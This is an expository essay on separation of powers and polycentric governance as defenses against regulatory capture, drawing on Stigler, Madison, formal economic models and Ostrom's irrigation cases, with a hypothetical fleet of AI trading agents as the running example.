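# Separation of powers and polycentric governance as defenses against the capture of a single enforcer

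## What it means to capture an enforcer, and four ways to divide authority

Separation of powers and polycentric governance both divide the authority to enforce rules, so that nobody can control enforcement by controlling a single body. Separation of powers, which comes from the constitutional thought of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, has different bodies make, execute and judge rules. Polycentric governance spreads authority across several overlapping, formally independent centres, with none in full control. Scholars developed it largely by studying how cities supply services such as policing and how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. Both traditions start from the problem that a rule protects people only as well as the body that enforces it, and the people subject to enforcement often have good reasons to weaken that body.

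An enforcer is a body, such as a tax inspectorate, that can detect breaches of a rule and penalize whoever breaks it. An ethics board that can only give advice is not an enforcer.

Some of those an enforcer oversees may now be AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act in the world with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers, chose stock and set prices by itself, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), how much an agent does without asking depends on how people configure it, and what it can act on depends on the tools they give it. The paper also notes that agents can devise and run new trading strategies faster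 and more cheaply than human traders.

Suppose a firm runs a fleet of AI trading agents that buy and sell shares on one exchange at home and another abroad. The law in both countries forbids manipulation, such as placing large orders only to cancel them once the price has moved. Four bodies oversee the firm. A licensing office writes the conditions for trading and decides whether the fleet may trade. An inspector reads the trading records, can suspend the fleet and can bring charges. A court hears the charges and sets fines. A foreign regulator can bar the fleet from the exchange abroad.

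### Capture

Capture means that an enforcer comes to serve those it polices, or some other narrow interest. The best-known explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He began with the state's power to coerce, which private firms lack and many would like to use. He argued that established firms usually prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

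Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because resisting would take each of them more effort than it is worth. He put the cost of American quotas on imported oil at 5 billion dollars a year or more, which comes to about 25 dollars for each of roughly 200 million Americans. To fight the quotas, a voter would have to learn that they existed and work out what they cost. Because elections are infrequent and decide all issues at once, the voter would also have to find a candidate who opposed the quotas and was acceptable on everything else. Each oil company had far more at stake than each voter. An industry in that position offers politicians votes and resources, including campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers, in return for what it wants. If a politician turns down ten large industries, all ten will work to elect a more obliging successor, and the politician can expect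 little support in return from voters who didn't notice the refusals.

Stigler applied the argument to the enforcers themselves. Economists had long criticized the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads, for favoring the railroads. He thought this made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would change nothing, and that someone would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the railroads.

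Stigler offered limited evidence for his theory. Across 48 states in the early 1930s, he found stricter weight limits on trucks where railroads ran shorter hauls, which is where trucks threatened them most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that long hauls may simply be more common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so the pattern could reflect safety rather than railroad influence. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article and adopted environmental rules that industry had fought. It therefore seems best to accept Stigler's point that every enforcer faces steady pressure, but to leave open how often that pressure succeeds.

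Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a deliberately strict test for claiming that an enforcer has been captured. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. A rule that happens to suit an industry does not qualify, since drift, error or coincidence could explain it. They accept that their test will miss some real cases. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public still does better with the enforcer than without one, from strong capture, where it would do better to abolish or replace the enforcer. The American agencies in their volume mostly look weakly captured at worst. This matters for any plan to divide authority, because the alternative may be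 a single enforcer that is partly captured but still useful.

The ways to capture an enforcer are fairly well known. The most obvious is money, which need not be a bribe. Stigler suspected that so many politicians were lawyers because anyone can send business to a law firm. Job offers may work even better. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a firm can prefer offering a future job to paying a bribe, because everyone can see the hiring. An inspector who sees two predecessors move to well-paid posts at the trading firm can infer, without any secret meeting, that going easy on the firm may lead to a job there, and investigators looking for a corrupt bargain will not find one.

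Writers on AI worry most about capture through regulators' dependence on the industry's information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) ties the risk of capture to rapid innovation, firms knowing more than regulators and the concentration of resources in few hands, all of which describe the AI industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern directly by extracting the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Firms therefore do not appear to be flooding regulators with technical material through public comments. The study could not cover private briefings, which leave no such record.

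Persuasion shapes what officials think the problem is. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024 about how AI companies influence American policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and deference to status in 7. Most experts feared that capture would bring weak rules or none, whereas the firms Stigler described wanted strict rules to keep out rivals. Most also thought that American AI policy was not captured at the time.

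The last route is control of appointments. Whoever picks the head of the licensing office can redirect it without corrupting anyone, and that may be the government. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this the inverse of capture, in which the regulator itself is the threat, and cites the American government's conversion of its AI safety institute into a body with a different remit. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would also attract many special interests outside the regulated industry, since advanced AI could upset so many established positions.

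### Being outgrown

An honest enforcer can also fail by being outgrown. Unlike a captured enforcer, which could act but won't, an outgrown one is willing to act but can no longer understand, detect or stop what it polices. Suppose the inspector has turned down every job offer, but the fleet now trades in patterns that no one on the staff can read, and the manipulation arises from the combined orders of many agents, with no single order looking wrong on its own.

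A captured inspector and one who cannot follow the firm's trades can look the same from outside, because neither reports violations, but they call for different remedies. Banning inspectors from working for the firm after they leave office helps against capture but does not help them understand the trades. Hiring engineers from the industry improves understanding but may make capture through career prospects more likely. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because an inspector who cannot read the records has to rely on the firm's explanation of them.

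Gardhouse and colleagues see a danger that regulators under the European Union's AI Act will be outgrown by the AI agents they oversee. Effective oversight of agents requires deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide. Occasional checks also do not equip regulators to monitor agents continuously or intervene when necessary.

### Four ways to divide authority

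People often use "separation of powers" for several different arrangements. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2013) distinguishes them in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, and most of what follows draws on his distinctions.

Authority can be divided by function, with one body writing the rules, another applying them and another judging disputes. The licensing office, the inspector and the court roughly fit this pattern. Waldron defends this division for the order it imposes. Before the state acts against a particular person, it must lay down a general rule for everyone, and then a court must find that the person's conduct falls under it.

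Mutual veto goes further by giving one body power over what another does. The inspector might have to countersign every licence, or the court might be able to annul one. Bodies can have separate functions without having this power over each other, which is why Waldron treats checks and balances as a separate principle.

Authority can also be divided by level or territory, as between nation and province or between home and abroad. Stigler saw some protection in having many levels of government, since people have more reason to inform themselves about a local school than about a whole state's school system. The EU's AI Act also divides enforcement by level, between national authorities and a central AI Office.

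Finally, several bodies can do the same job in competition. If the trading firm could operate in both countries under a licence from either, the licensing office and its foreign counterpart would be rivals. Waldron's list omits this arrangement, which matters more to the polycentric tradition. Its effect depends heavily on whether the firm or the people the rule protects choose between the bodies.

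### Who can act alone, and who must agree

Each of these divisions leaves open how many bodies it takes to get something done. Under redundant enforcement, any one of several enforcers can stop or punish a breach alone. Under joint consent, several bodies must all agree before something may happen.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models two reviewers examining a project. Each approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, because the reviewers have some ability to tell them apart. If one approval is enough, a project passes with probability p(2 − p), where p is p₁ for a good project and p₂ for a bad one. If both must approve, it passes with probability p². With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones pass when one approval is enough, compared with 64% and 9% when both reviewers must approve.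 An intermediate rule, requiring a majority of three such reviewers, would pass about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones.

The two-reviewer rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice turns on whether a project with a split verdict is worth having. Let a be the share of good projects, x₁ the gain from a good one and x₂ the loss from a bad one. Requiring both approvals is better when

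a·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂).

The more damage a bad project can do, the stronger the case for joint consent.

How the model applies to enforcement depends on what the "project" is. If it is a licence, a bad project is a dangerous fleet asking to trade. If it is a penalty, a good project is a fine on a guilty firm. Sah and Stiglitz wrote about honest mistakes, but capture fits easily into their model as a reviewer who always approves the licence and never approves the fine. The table keeps the same two probabilities and adds one captured reviewer.

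| Chance that it goes through | One approval is enough | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a dangerous fleet, both reviewers honest | 51% | 9% |
| Licence for a dangerous fleet, one captured | 100% | 30% |
| Fine on a guilty firm, both reviewers honest | 96% | 64% |
| Fine on a guilty firm, one captured | 80% | 0% |

Requiring joint consent for a permission protects the public. A firm with a dangerous fleet needs approval from every reviewer, and any one of them can refuse, so the arrangement works as redundant enforcement. When a punishment requires joint consent, the requirement protects the accused, and a guilty firm can escape punishment by capturing one reviewer. Waldron's sequence of general rule and then judgment is a form of joint consent to punishment. It protects citizens from an arbitrary state, but it can also protect a trading firm from a fine it deserves.

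These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which may not be true of real enforcers, and if each reviewer can tell good from bad at least somewhat. If an enforcer is completely outgrown, p₁ equals p₂, and no arrangement of such reviewers will separate the sound fleets from the dangerous ones.

### Four positions on the trading fleet

There are four positions on how to police the firm and its agents. The constitutional position, classically stated by James Madison, is that the licensing office, the inspector and the court should each have the means and the motive to resist the others, so that capturing one of them is not enough. The polycentric position, associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, is that the home bodies and the foreign regulator should have overlapping authority and be able to act independently, and that investors should be free to leave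 a market whose regulator fails them. Supporters of a single strong enforcer argue that four small bodies will leave gaps and never match the firm's expertise, so one body should have the staff, the data and the power to halt the fleet. Others want to divide powers among the AI agents themselves, with one agent proposing each trade, another approving it and a third auditing the result, because they expect human officials to fall behind however they are organised.

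## The constitutional case: give rival offices the means to resist each other

The constitutional case is based on the assumption that people in office can't be relied on to restrain themselves. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that anyone who holds power tends to abuse it until something stops them. He therefore wanted government arranged so that "power should be a check to power", and used the English constitution as his example.

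### Montesquieu's three powers

In book XI, chapter 6, Montesquieu distinguished making laws, executing them (which for him included war and foreign affairs) and judging crimes and disputes. He argued against combining any two of these powers. A body that both makes and executes laws may pass tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law can decide cases arbitrarily, because no rule binds the judge in advance. A judge who also commands the executive can behave like an oppressor. Montesquieu wanted citizens to have the peace of mind that comes from not needing to fear one another or their rulers. Protecting the public from a powerful firm is a different aim, so his argument needs some adapting to serve it.

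Montesquieu also specified how each power could check the others. He distinguished the power to make or amend a decision, which he called resolving, from the power to annul someone else's, which he called rejecting. The two houses of the legislature, one for the nobles and one for the people, could reject each other's bills. The monarch could reject bills too, since otherwise the legislature would soon strip away the monarch's powers. The legislature could not halt the executive, which often has to act quickly, but it could examine how ministers had carried out the laws and punish them for giving bad counsel. Montesquieu also wanted one person to head the executive so that it could act quickly, a point that Alexander Hamilton later took much further in *The Federalist 70*. He saw that powers able to block each other might end up doing nothing. He hoped that events would force them to move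 together, but gave little argument for this.

Montesquieu observed that Venice had one council to make laws, another to execute them and a third to judge. But because the members of all three came from the same nobility, he thought they amounted to almost one power. Separate offices give little protection if a single group fills them all. His account of England is less reliable, and the editor of the *Modern History Sourcebook* notes that he idealized its constitution.

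### What the doctrine forbids, and why writing it down is not enough

James Madison took up the argument forty years later, in newspaper essays defending the proposed Constitution of the United States. Its opponents complained that the draft mixed powers Montesquieu had wanted to keep apart. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that gathering all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but he thought the critics had misread the doctrine. It forbids those who hold the whole power of one department from also exercising the whole power of another, but allows one department to have a part in the work of another, or some control over it.

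His evidence was that nobody had kept the powers fully apart, including the English, whom Montesquieu admired. The king made treaties that had the force of law, appointed the judges and could veto bills, while one house of Parliament served as the highest court of appeal. The American states also mixed the powers. Maryland declared that the three powers should be forever separate, yet its legislature chose the head of its executive. On this reading, the inspector who oversees the trading fleet may suspend it for a week, even though a suspension resembles a court's penalty. A single office that wrote the trading conditions, brought the charges and set the fines would violate the doctrine.

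Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), went further and argued that some overlap between departments is necessary. Most of the states had written down the limits of each department and trusted those "parchment barriers" to hold. Madison gave two examples of their failure, and for the first, Virginia, he relied on its former governor, Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson reported that the legislature had often decided disputes that belonged to the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. Judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, so they were unlikely to object. If they did, the legislature could pass its decision as a law, which bound them.

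In Pennsylvania, a council of censors reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had broken the state constitution by passing many laws without first printing the bills for the public and by changing judges' salaries, which were supposed to be fixed. The executive had also broken the constitution, although Madison attributed many of those breaches to the war.

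Two states chosen by an advocate show how written limits fail, but not how often. In both, one body controlled other people's pay, and in Virginia the officials who should have resisted had no means of doing so.

### The argument of Federalist 51

Madison's remedy comes in *The Federalist 51* (1788), which can be set out in seven steps:

1. People who hold power will try to extend it. Angels would need no controls, but angels do not govern.
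2. Elections are the main control on officials, and experience shows that a government needs further precautions.
3. Written boundaries between offices do not hold by themselves.
4. Each office should have a will of its own, which means that the other offices have as little say as possible over who fills it and what they earn.
5. Each office should have a legal weapon that matches the attack it is likely to face.
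6. Each official should gain or lose personally as the office gains or loses power.
7. An official who tries to take over another office's powers will then meet somebody with both the means and the motive to resist.

The first three steps explain why a government needs internal checks. Those checks work only if each office has the motive, means and independence to resist the others.

Motive is the most original and least developed part of Madison's argument. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" and that an official's personal interest must be connected with the rights of the office, but he said little about what would connect them. An inspector who hopes to be promoted for catching manipulators has a reason to defend the power to open trading records, while one who expects to leave for another job in a year has little reason to do so.

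An office needs powers it can use, and Madison saw that the strongest power may not be the best one. He worried that an executive with an absolute veto would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. An inspector whose only power was to close the whole exchange would have the same problem. Madison also expected the legislature to be the strongest department, so he wanted to weaken it by dividing it into two houses, elected in different ways and with as little connection to each other as possible.

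To keep the departments independent, Madison ideally wanted the people to choose the members of each one through entirely separate channels. He made an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure would soon free them from any sense of obligation to whoever appointed them. His text is mainly about stopping one office from controlling another. The argument also requires that no outsider control them all, which Montesquieu's example of Venice illustrates better. If the trading firm could choose the head of the licensing office, the inspector and the judge, they might still hold separate offices with formidable powers, but none of them would use those powers against the firm.

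The argument is also hard to apply to capture because Madison's officials resist encroachment, meaning one office's attempt to take another's powers. If the firm captures the licensing office, which then approves a dangerous fleet, the inspector has lost no powers and so has no Madisonian reason to object. To produce resistance, the design has to make one office face consequences for another's failure, for instance by requiring the inspector to countersign each licence and answer publicly for the result.

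Madison saw a second layer of protection in America's "compound republic". The people first divide power between the national government and the states, and each then divides its share among departments. He called this a "double security" because the two governments control each other while each also controls itself.

### Two bodies and one budget

Two centuries later, *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) turned part of this reasoning into a formal economic model. The model treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which settles who decides but cannot specify every decision, leaving officials room to serve themselves. Elections limit this abuse but do not end it. Separating the executive from the legislature limits it further if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy requires both to agree. The two bodies then discipline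 each other to the voters' advantage, and voters can also learn things from them that a single ruler would hide.

Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrowed the mechanism and stated it in a simple form. Economists call what officials take for themselves at the public's expense "rents". Leaving policy aside, each body's satisfaction is

a × (its own rents) − b × (the other body's rents),

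where a and b are both positive, so each likes its own rents and resents its rival's. The executive first sets the total amount of rents, up to some maximum. The legislature then divides that total between the two bodies. Since the legislature moves last, it will keep everything. The executive foresees this and sees that any total above zero would only enrich its rival, so it sets the total at zero. Without checks, the executive decides everything alone and takes the maximum. Forteza and Pereyra accept that zero is an extreme result and that real checks will leak.

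Dividing power among offices without requiring them to agree can be worse than not dividing it at all. In a hypothetical example, a government has a budget of 100 a year, and its officials value next year's money 80% as much as this year's. Taking an amount r every year is then worth r ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5r, to an official. Voters re-elect an official who takes no more than a set limit and dismiss one who takes more.

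A single official can seize the whole treasury of 100 and lose office, or take r every year and stay. Staying is at least as attractive when 5r ≥ 100, so voters have to tolerate rents of 20 a year. If they set the limit any lower, the official will do better by emptying the treasury and leaving.

If two officials can each draw independently on the same treasury and one takes only r, the other can seize the remaining 100 − r. To deter either from doing so, voters need 5r ≥ 100 − r, which makes r about 16.7. Each official takes that amount, so the public loses about 33 a year.

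| Who controls the budget of 100 | Officials take | Left for the public |
|---|---|---|
| One official, no elections | 100 | 0 |
| One official, with elections | 20 | 80 |
| Two officials, each able to draw alone, with elections | 33 | 67 |
| One sets total rents, a rival divides them | 0 | 100 |

Economists call this a common-pool problem. Several people draw on one stock, and each keeps all of what they take but bears only part of the loss. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of their paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warned that separation can harm voters when it creates this kind of problem. In the last row, requiring joint consent for permission to take money out protects the public, which agrees with Sah and Stiglitz's result for licences with two reviewers.

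Separating powers may reduce the supply of public goods as well as politicians' rents. In a later model, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (2000), in *Comparative Politics and Public Finance*, compared presidential systems such as the American one with parliamentary systems, where a cohesive majority both governs and legislates. In the model, parliamentary politicians take more rents but also come closer to supplying the public goods that voters want. Persson and Tabellini, in *The Size and Scope of Government*, compared countries around 1990 and found strong support for one of the model's predictions, that presidential systems have smaller governments. This does not show that their officials steal less, because a government can also be small when it fails to provide useful services.

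Deadlock may be less dangerous than Montesquieu feared. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, modelled a president who can act alone and one who needs the consent of Congress. They found that adding a body with a veto need not affect how likely policy is to change, and that voters rely less on electoral punishment, a crude tool, when such internal checks exist.

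The mechanism can also fail if the two branches cooperate. If the legislature could credibly promise the executive half of whatever total the executive set, the executive would set it at 100, each would take 50, and the voters would get nothing. Rivals cannot easily strike this bargain, because the legislature moves last and would break its promise. Partners who expect to work together for years might keep it. Partners who are glad to see each other prosper would not need a promise. In Forteza and Pereyra's formula, their b would be negative, and the executive would set the maximum total to benefit its ally.

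### When officials follow their party

Political parties create such partnerships, which are the basis of the main objection to Madison. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, by the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes (2006), argued that American officials follow their party more than their office. A member of Congress needs voters, donors and allies, and gains little personally from Congress being powerful. If the president belongs to the same party, the member usually does better by helping the president succeed than by defending the rights of the legislature. How strongly the branches check each other therefore depends on whether different parties hold them. When one party holds both, they keep their formal powers but their rivalry largely disappears.

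The political scientist Steven Taylor makes the same point more bluntly in *Checks and Balances are not What they are Cracked up to be*, writing that the framers did not foresee that partisan ambitions would outweigh institutional ones. This challenges the sixth step of Madison's argument, the tie between the official's interest and the office. It does not dispute that the offices have the means to resist each other, so most of the replies look for somebody else with a motive to use those means.

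Under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and another holds at least one house of Congress, party ambition gives the branches the motive to resist each other that Madison expected from pride of office. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* says that several notable clashes between the branches would not have happened under unified government. But checks that depend on divided government are intermittent. They are weakest just after one party has won the presidency and both houses of Congress, which is when a party that wanted to take over the enforcers would have its best chance.

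Courts do not change hands at each election. Madison's point about permanent tenure still has some force, since judges with jobs for life need not please anyone to keep them. But tenure does not change a judge's beliefs, so a president can appoint someone who already agrees with him. New America observes that it was mainly liberal justices who resisted the first Trump administration, while the conservative Supreme Court upheld its travel ban. Governments can also change who sits on a court. Forteza and Pereyra recount that presidents Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Carlos Menem in Argentina manipulated the membership of their supreme courts to gain control over the judiciary. They also note that voters have sometimes backed leaders who loosened such checks. Heads of regulatory agencies do not have life tenure, and *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned whether a president may dismiss a member of the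 Federal Trade Commission at will.

Federalism is less vulnerable to the objection. Even when one party controls the whole national government, its rivals usually govern some of the states, which have their own prosecutors, budgets and voters. Montesquieu had argued similarly that someone who seized power in one member of a confederation would face the other members, whose forces remained independent. Madison also thought that a large republic would contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite for an unjust purpose. National parties weaken this argument from size, because they exist to unite many interests into a majority. They weaken the argument from separate state governments less, unless the same party wins those too or national law overrides the states' powers.

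A more deliberate remedy is to give powers of resistance to the opposition party instead of to an office. Levinson and Pildes recommended looking at such rights. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, can require it to set up a committee of inquiry, so the governing majority cannot block an investigation by voting against it. This gives the power to those who most want to embarrass the government, so the check does not depend on loyalty to an institution. However, they may also use it to harass a government that has done nothing wrong, and an inquiry can expose misconduct without stopping it.

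Formal work suggests that checks can still be worth having when politicians belong to parties. *Separation of powers with ideological parties* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2021) models voters and politicians who care about both rents and ideology. In the model, checks made a majority of voters better off where politics was highly polarized and uncompetitive, because they helped to discipline incumbents and select better ones without causing gridlock. Checks could leave voters worse off where most rents went undetected and reform was not pressing.

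All of these replies treat a dominant party as the threat. An industry is a harder case because it can support both parties at once. Stigler's account of regulation already allowed for this, since the industries he described would back any politician who helped them. If the trading firm gives money to both the government and the opposition, the opposition may choose not to open an inquiry even though it has the right to.

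## The polycentric case: many overlapping enforcers and members who can leave

Madison relied on officials to resist other officials, so an industry that wins over all of them meets no resistance. The polycentric tradition lets the people whom a rule protects help choose, watch and pay their enforcers. Where possible, they can also leave an enforcer that fails them for another one, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit.

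### Many governments in one metropolis

The tradition began with an argument about American cities. A metropolitan area such as Los Angeles contained many cities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them into one government to end the duplication. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) nicknamed such a government "Gargantua" and doubted that it would work as well as the reformers hoped. They called the existing arrangement a polycentric political system, and said that how well it worked depended on whether the local governments competed, made contracts with each other and settled their disputes, which researchers would have to find out in each case. Vincent Ostrom and his wife Elinor developed the idea over several decades.

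Ostrom and colleagues accepted that a large government suits some tasks, such as running an airport or importing water. But they expected such a government to respond slowly to small groups of residents, who might wait two or three years for a new sidewalk even if they paid for it themselves. Where there were many governments, residents could compare what neighboring cities provided and charged, and move to the one they preferred. A city could also leave a supplier without its residents having to move. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began in 1954, new cities near Los Angeles bought policing from the county at a set price for each patrol car on continuous duty, and a dissatisfied city could provide the service itself.

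According to the same article, competition between governments works only when the benefits and harms of a service stay inside each government's borders. Pasadena suffered badly from smog but covered too little of the region to control it. A city that enforced pollution rules alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage, so each city could excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. Problems of this kind need a larger body, or a court that can bind all the parties. Share manipulation is more like smog than like police patrols because orders on one exchange can move prices on another, so an investor who leaves the home market may not escape the trading fleet.

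In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the reformers' claim on the police. They compared large and small departments serving similar neighborhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralized department did better than the smaller ones across their measures. They also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that the most efficient departments in areas with many departments produced more from the same resources than those in areas with few. However, areas did better when a few suppliers provided radio communications and crime laboratories for everybody.

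These studies are good evidence against the view that bigger police forces are always better. They are weaker evidence for overlapping enforcers, because Ostrom's group found that two departments rarely served the same residents. Most of the small forces worked in neighboring areas and did not check each other. The researchers also measured the quality and cost of the service, not how well departments resisted attempts to corrupt them.

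*Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) notes that Ostrom's findings supported community policing, which then spread widely in the United States, but that later research found it generally ineffective and often hard to sustain. The article attributes these failures to strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. If that is right, a local force can be formally independent and still do badly because of what state and federal agencies do.

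### Who watches the water in Valencia

Irrigation in eastern Spain shows overlapping enforcement more clearly. In *Governing the commons*, Elinor Ostrom (1990) asked how people who share a resource can keep each other from overusing it when each would gain by cheating. Little rain falls around Valencia, so farmers depend on canals from the river Turia. Eighty-four farmers from two of these canals met in 1435 to approve written rules on who could take water, who had to maintain the canals, which officials they would elect and what fines they would impose. Farmers there have met for the same purposes ever since.

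In an ordinary dry season, the farms along a channel take water in a fixed order. Each farmer opens a gate when the water arrives, takes as much as the crops need without wasting any, and lets the rest pass to the next farm. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line therefore waits nearby and has good reason to notice if the neighbor upstream wastes water or if somebody opens a gate out of turn.

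Guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canals. The farmers pay them, and the canal's chief officer, the syndic, appoints them. The farmers of each canal elect their syndic every two or three years, and the syndic must own and farm land that the canal serves. The syndics of seven canals also sit together as a water court, which has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside Valencia's cathedral. It hears cases without lawyers and in front of a crowd. The syndic of the canal involved in a case takes no part in the decision, and the others apply that canal's rules.

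| Who watches | What they can do about stolen water | Who can act against them |
|---|---|---|
| The next farmer in line | Object at once and accuse the thief in court | Ditch-riders, the syndic and other farmers |
| The ditch-rider | Patrol the canal and report the thief | The syndic, and any farmer who complains to the court |
| The syndic | Fine the thief and settle who gets water | The canal's voters, and the water court every week |
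| The water court | Hear the dispute and set fines and damages | The voters of each canal, who choose its members |

Suppose a farmer bribes the ditch-rider to ignore an extra hour of watering. The next farmer loses that hour and can see who took it. If the thief bribes the syndic too, the neighbor can take the case to the court, where that syndic has no vote. The thief would then have to win over most of the other six syndics, who answer to farmers on other canals and announce their decision in public a few days later. The thief would gain only one hour of water for a farm that is probably smaller than a hectare.

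An important part of the protection is that there is little to gain from cheating. A trading firm that could earn millions from manipulation might find it worth bribing every official in the chain. It might have more trouble bribing the next farmer in line, because the people who lose from each theft are present and know what they have lost, while investors who lose a little on each manipulated trade usually don't know it.

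Detailed enforcement records survive from Castellón, an irrigated plain with a similar system. Officials there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards began about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the other third. At the 1443 rate, a thief who had bribed every guard would still have faced farmers who brought almost 150 cases a year. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser kept the rest, so both gained from catching an offender.

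Ostrom used these records to estimate how often people cheated. Castellón had about 1,000 households in that century, and each would have had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books record about 200 thefts a year, which is less than 1% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, farmers would have resisted the temptation about 97% of the time.

Murcia, further south, made its judges hard to bribe in another way. Each month, officials draw lots among about 30 irrigation communities to choose the five syndics and two inspectors who sit on its water court. A landowner who bribed one syndic at the start of the year would get one vote out of seven, for about two months of the year on average, without knowing in advance which months.

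### Monitoring, rising penalties and nested bodies

Ostrom compared the Spanish systems with long-lived ones in Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. Their detailed rules had little in common, but she identified eight "design principles" behind them. Five describe the conditions in which rules are enforced. The resource and its users have clear boundaries. The rules fit local conditions and relate what people take to what they contribute. Most of those affected can help change the rules, users can settle disputes quickly and at little expense, and governments leave them free to organize. The other three concern monitoring, graduated sanctions and nested bodies.

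Ostrom's principle for monitoring is that the monitors either are users themselves or answer to the users. This was surprising because theorists expected people to leave such work to others, since whoever confronts a thief bears the burden while everybody shares the benefit. Ostrom gave several reasons why people do it anyway. Good rules can make watching almost effortless, as the fixed order of turns does in Valencia. Monitors also receive rewards, such as a share of the fines or the respect of their neighbors. The least obvious reason is that many farmers are willing to obey a rule as long as most others do, and watching the canal lets them check whether most others still obey.

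Several people watch for their own reasons, so the system has some redundancy, at least in detecting breaches and bringing charges. Ostrom observed that the failure of one mechanism did not lead to general rule-breaking.

Under graduated sanctions, a first or minor offense brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offenses bring larger ones. Fines in Castellón were usually a few pennies, although the rules allowed much more. In the Japanese villages that Ostrom described, mounted guards called detectives patrolled the common forests and meadows. They might settle a minor offense on the spot by demanding cash or rice wine, which they kept. The village would also confiscate the harvest and charge a fine for the return of the offender's tools and horse. Fines were higher for more serious offenses and for offenders less willing to make amends, and as a last resort the village could shun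 or banish someone.

Ostrom thought that graduated sanctions, which start with a light penalty, worked because most offenders were ordinary members having a bad year. A heavy fine on a farmer who stole water to save a crop would cause resentment, while a small one would stop the theft and show everyone else that the guards were watching. She did not think light penalties suited every breach. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when a single theft of water could be very damaging, the villagers did not trust even the guards, and all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night. Graduated sanctions therefore seem a poor fit for an AI agent whose first serious breach could cause a market crash.

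Nested bodies handle problems of different sizes at different levels. Ostrom's most detailed example is a federation of nine irrigation societies in the northern Philippines that together maintain a dam of bamboo, leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys the dam every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. Each society keeps its own accounts and runs its own affairs, but the heads of the nine form a board that decides when to rebuild the dam, and each society sends workers and materials. The societies divide the dam into seven sections, which lets the teams see how fast the others are working. In 1980, members owed an average of 39 days of hard and sometimes dangerous unpaid work, and they turned up for about 94% of those days.

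These societies also compensate their officials with the use of land at the far end of the canal, which is the first to go dry. If an official lets people upstream take too much water, his own field will run short.

It is harder to say how far these principles explain success. Ostrom called her list "quite speculative", and she chose cases that had lasted, so we cannot tell from them how many communities followed the principles and failed anyway. The political scientists Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed 91 relevant studies and found the principles well supported overall. They also suggested splitting some of the principles, for example by separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. This support is much broader than that from the original cases, but it comes from people who share forests, fisheries and water, and we cannot tell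 from it whether the same principles would restrain a large company.

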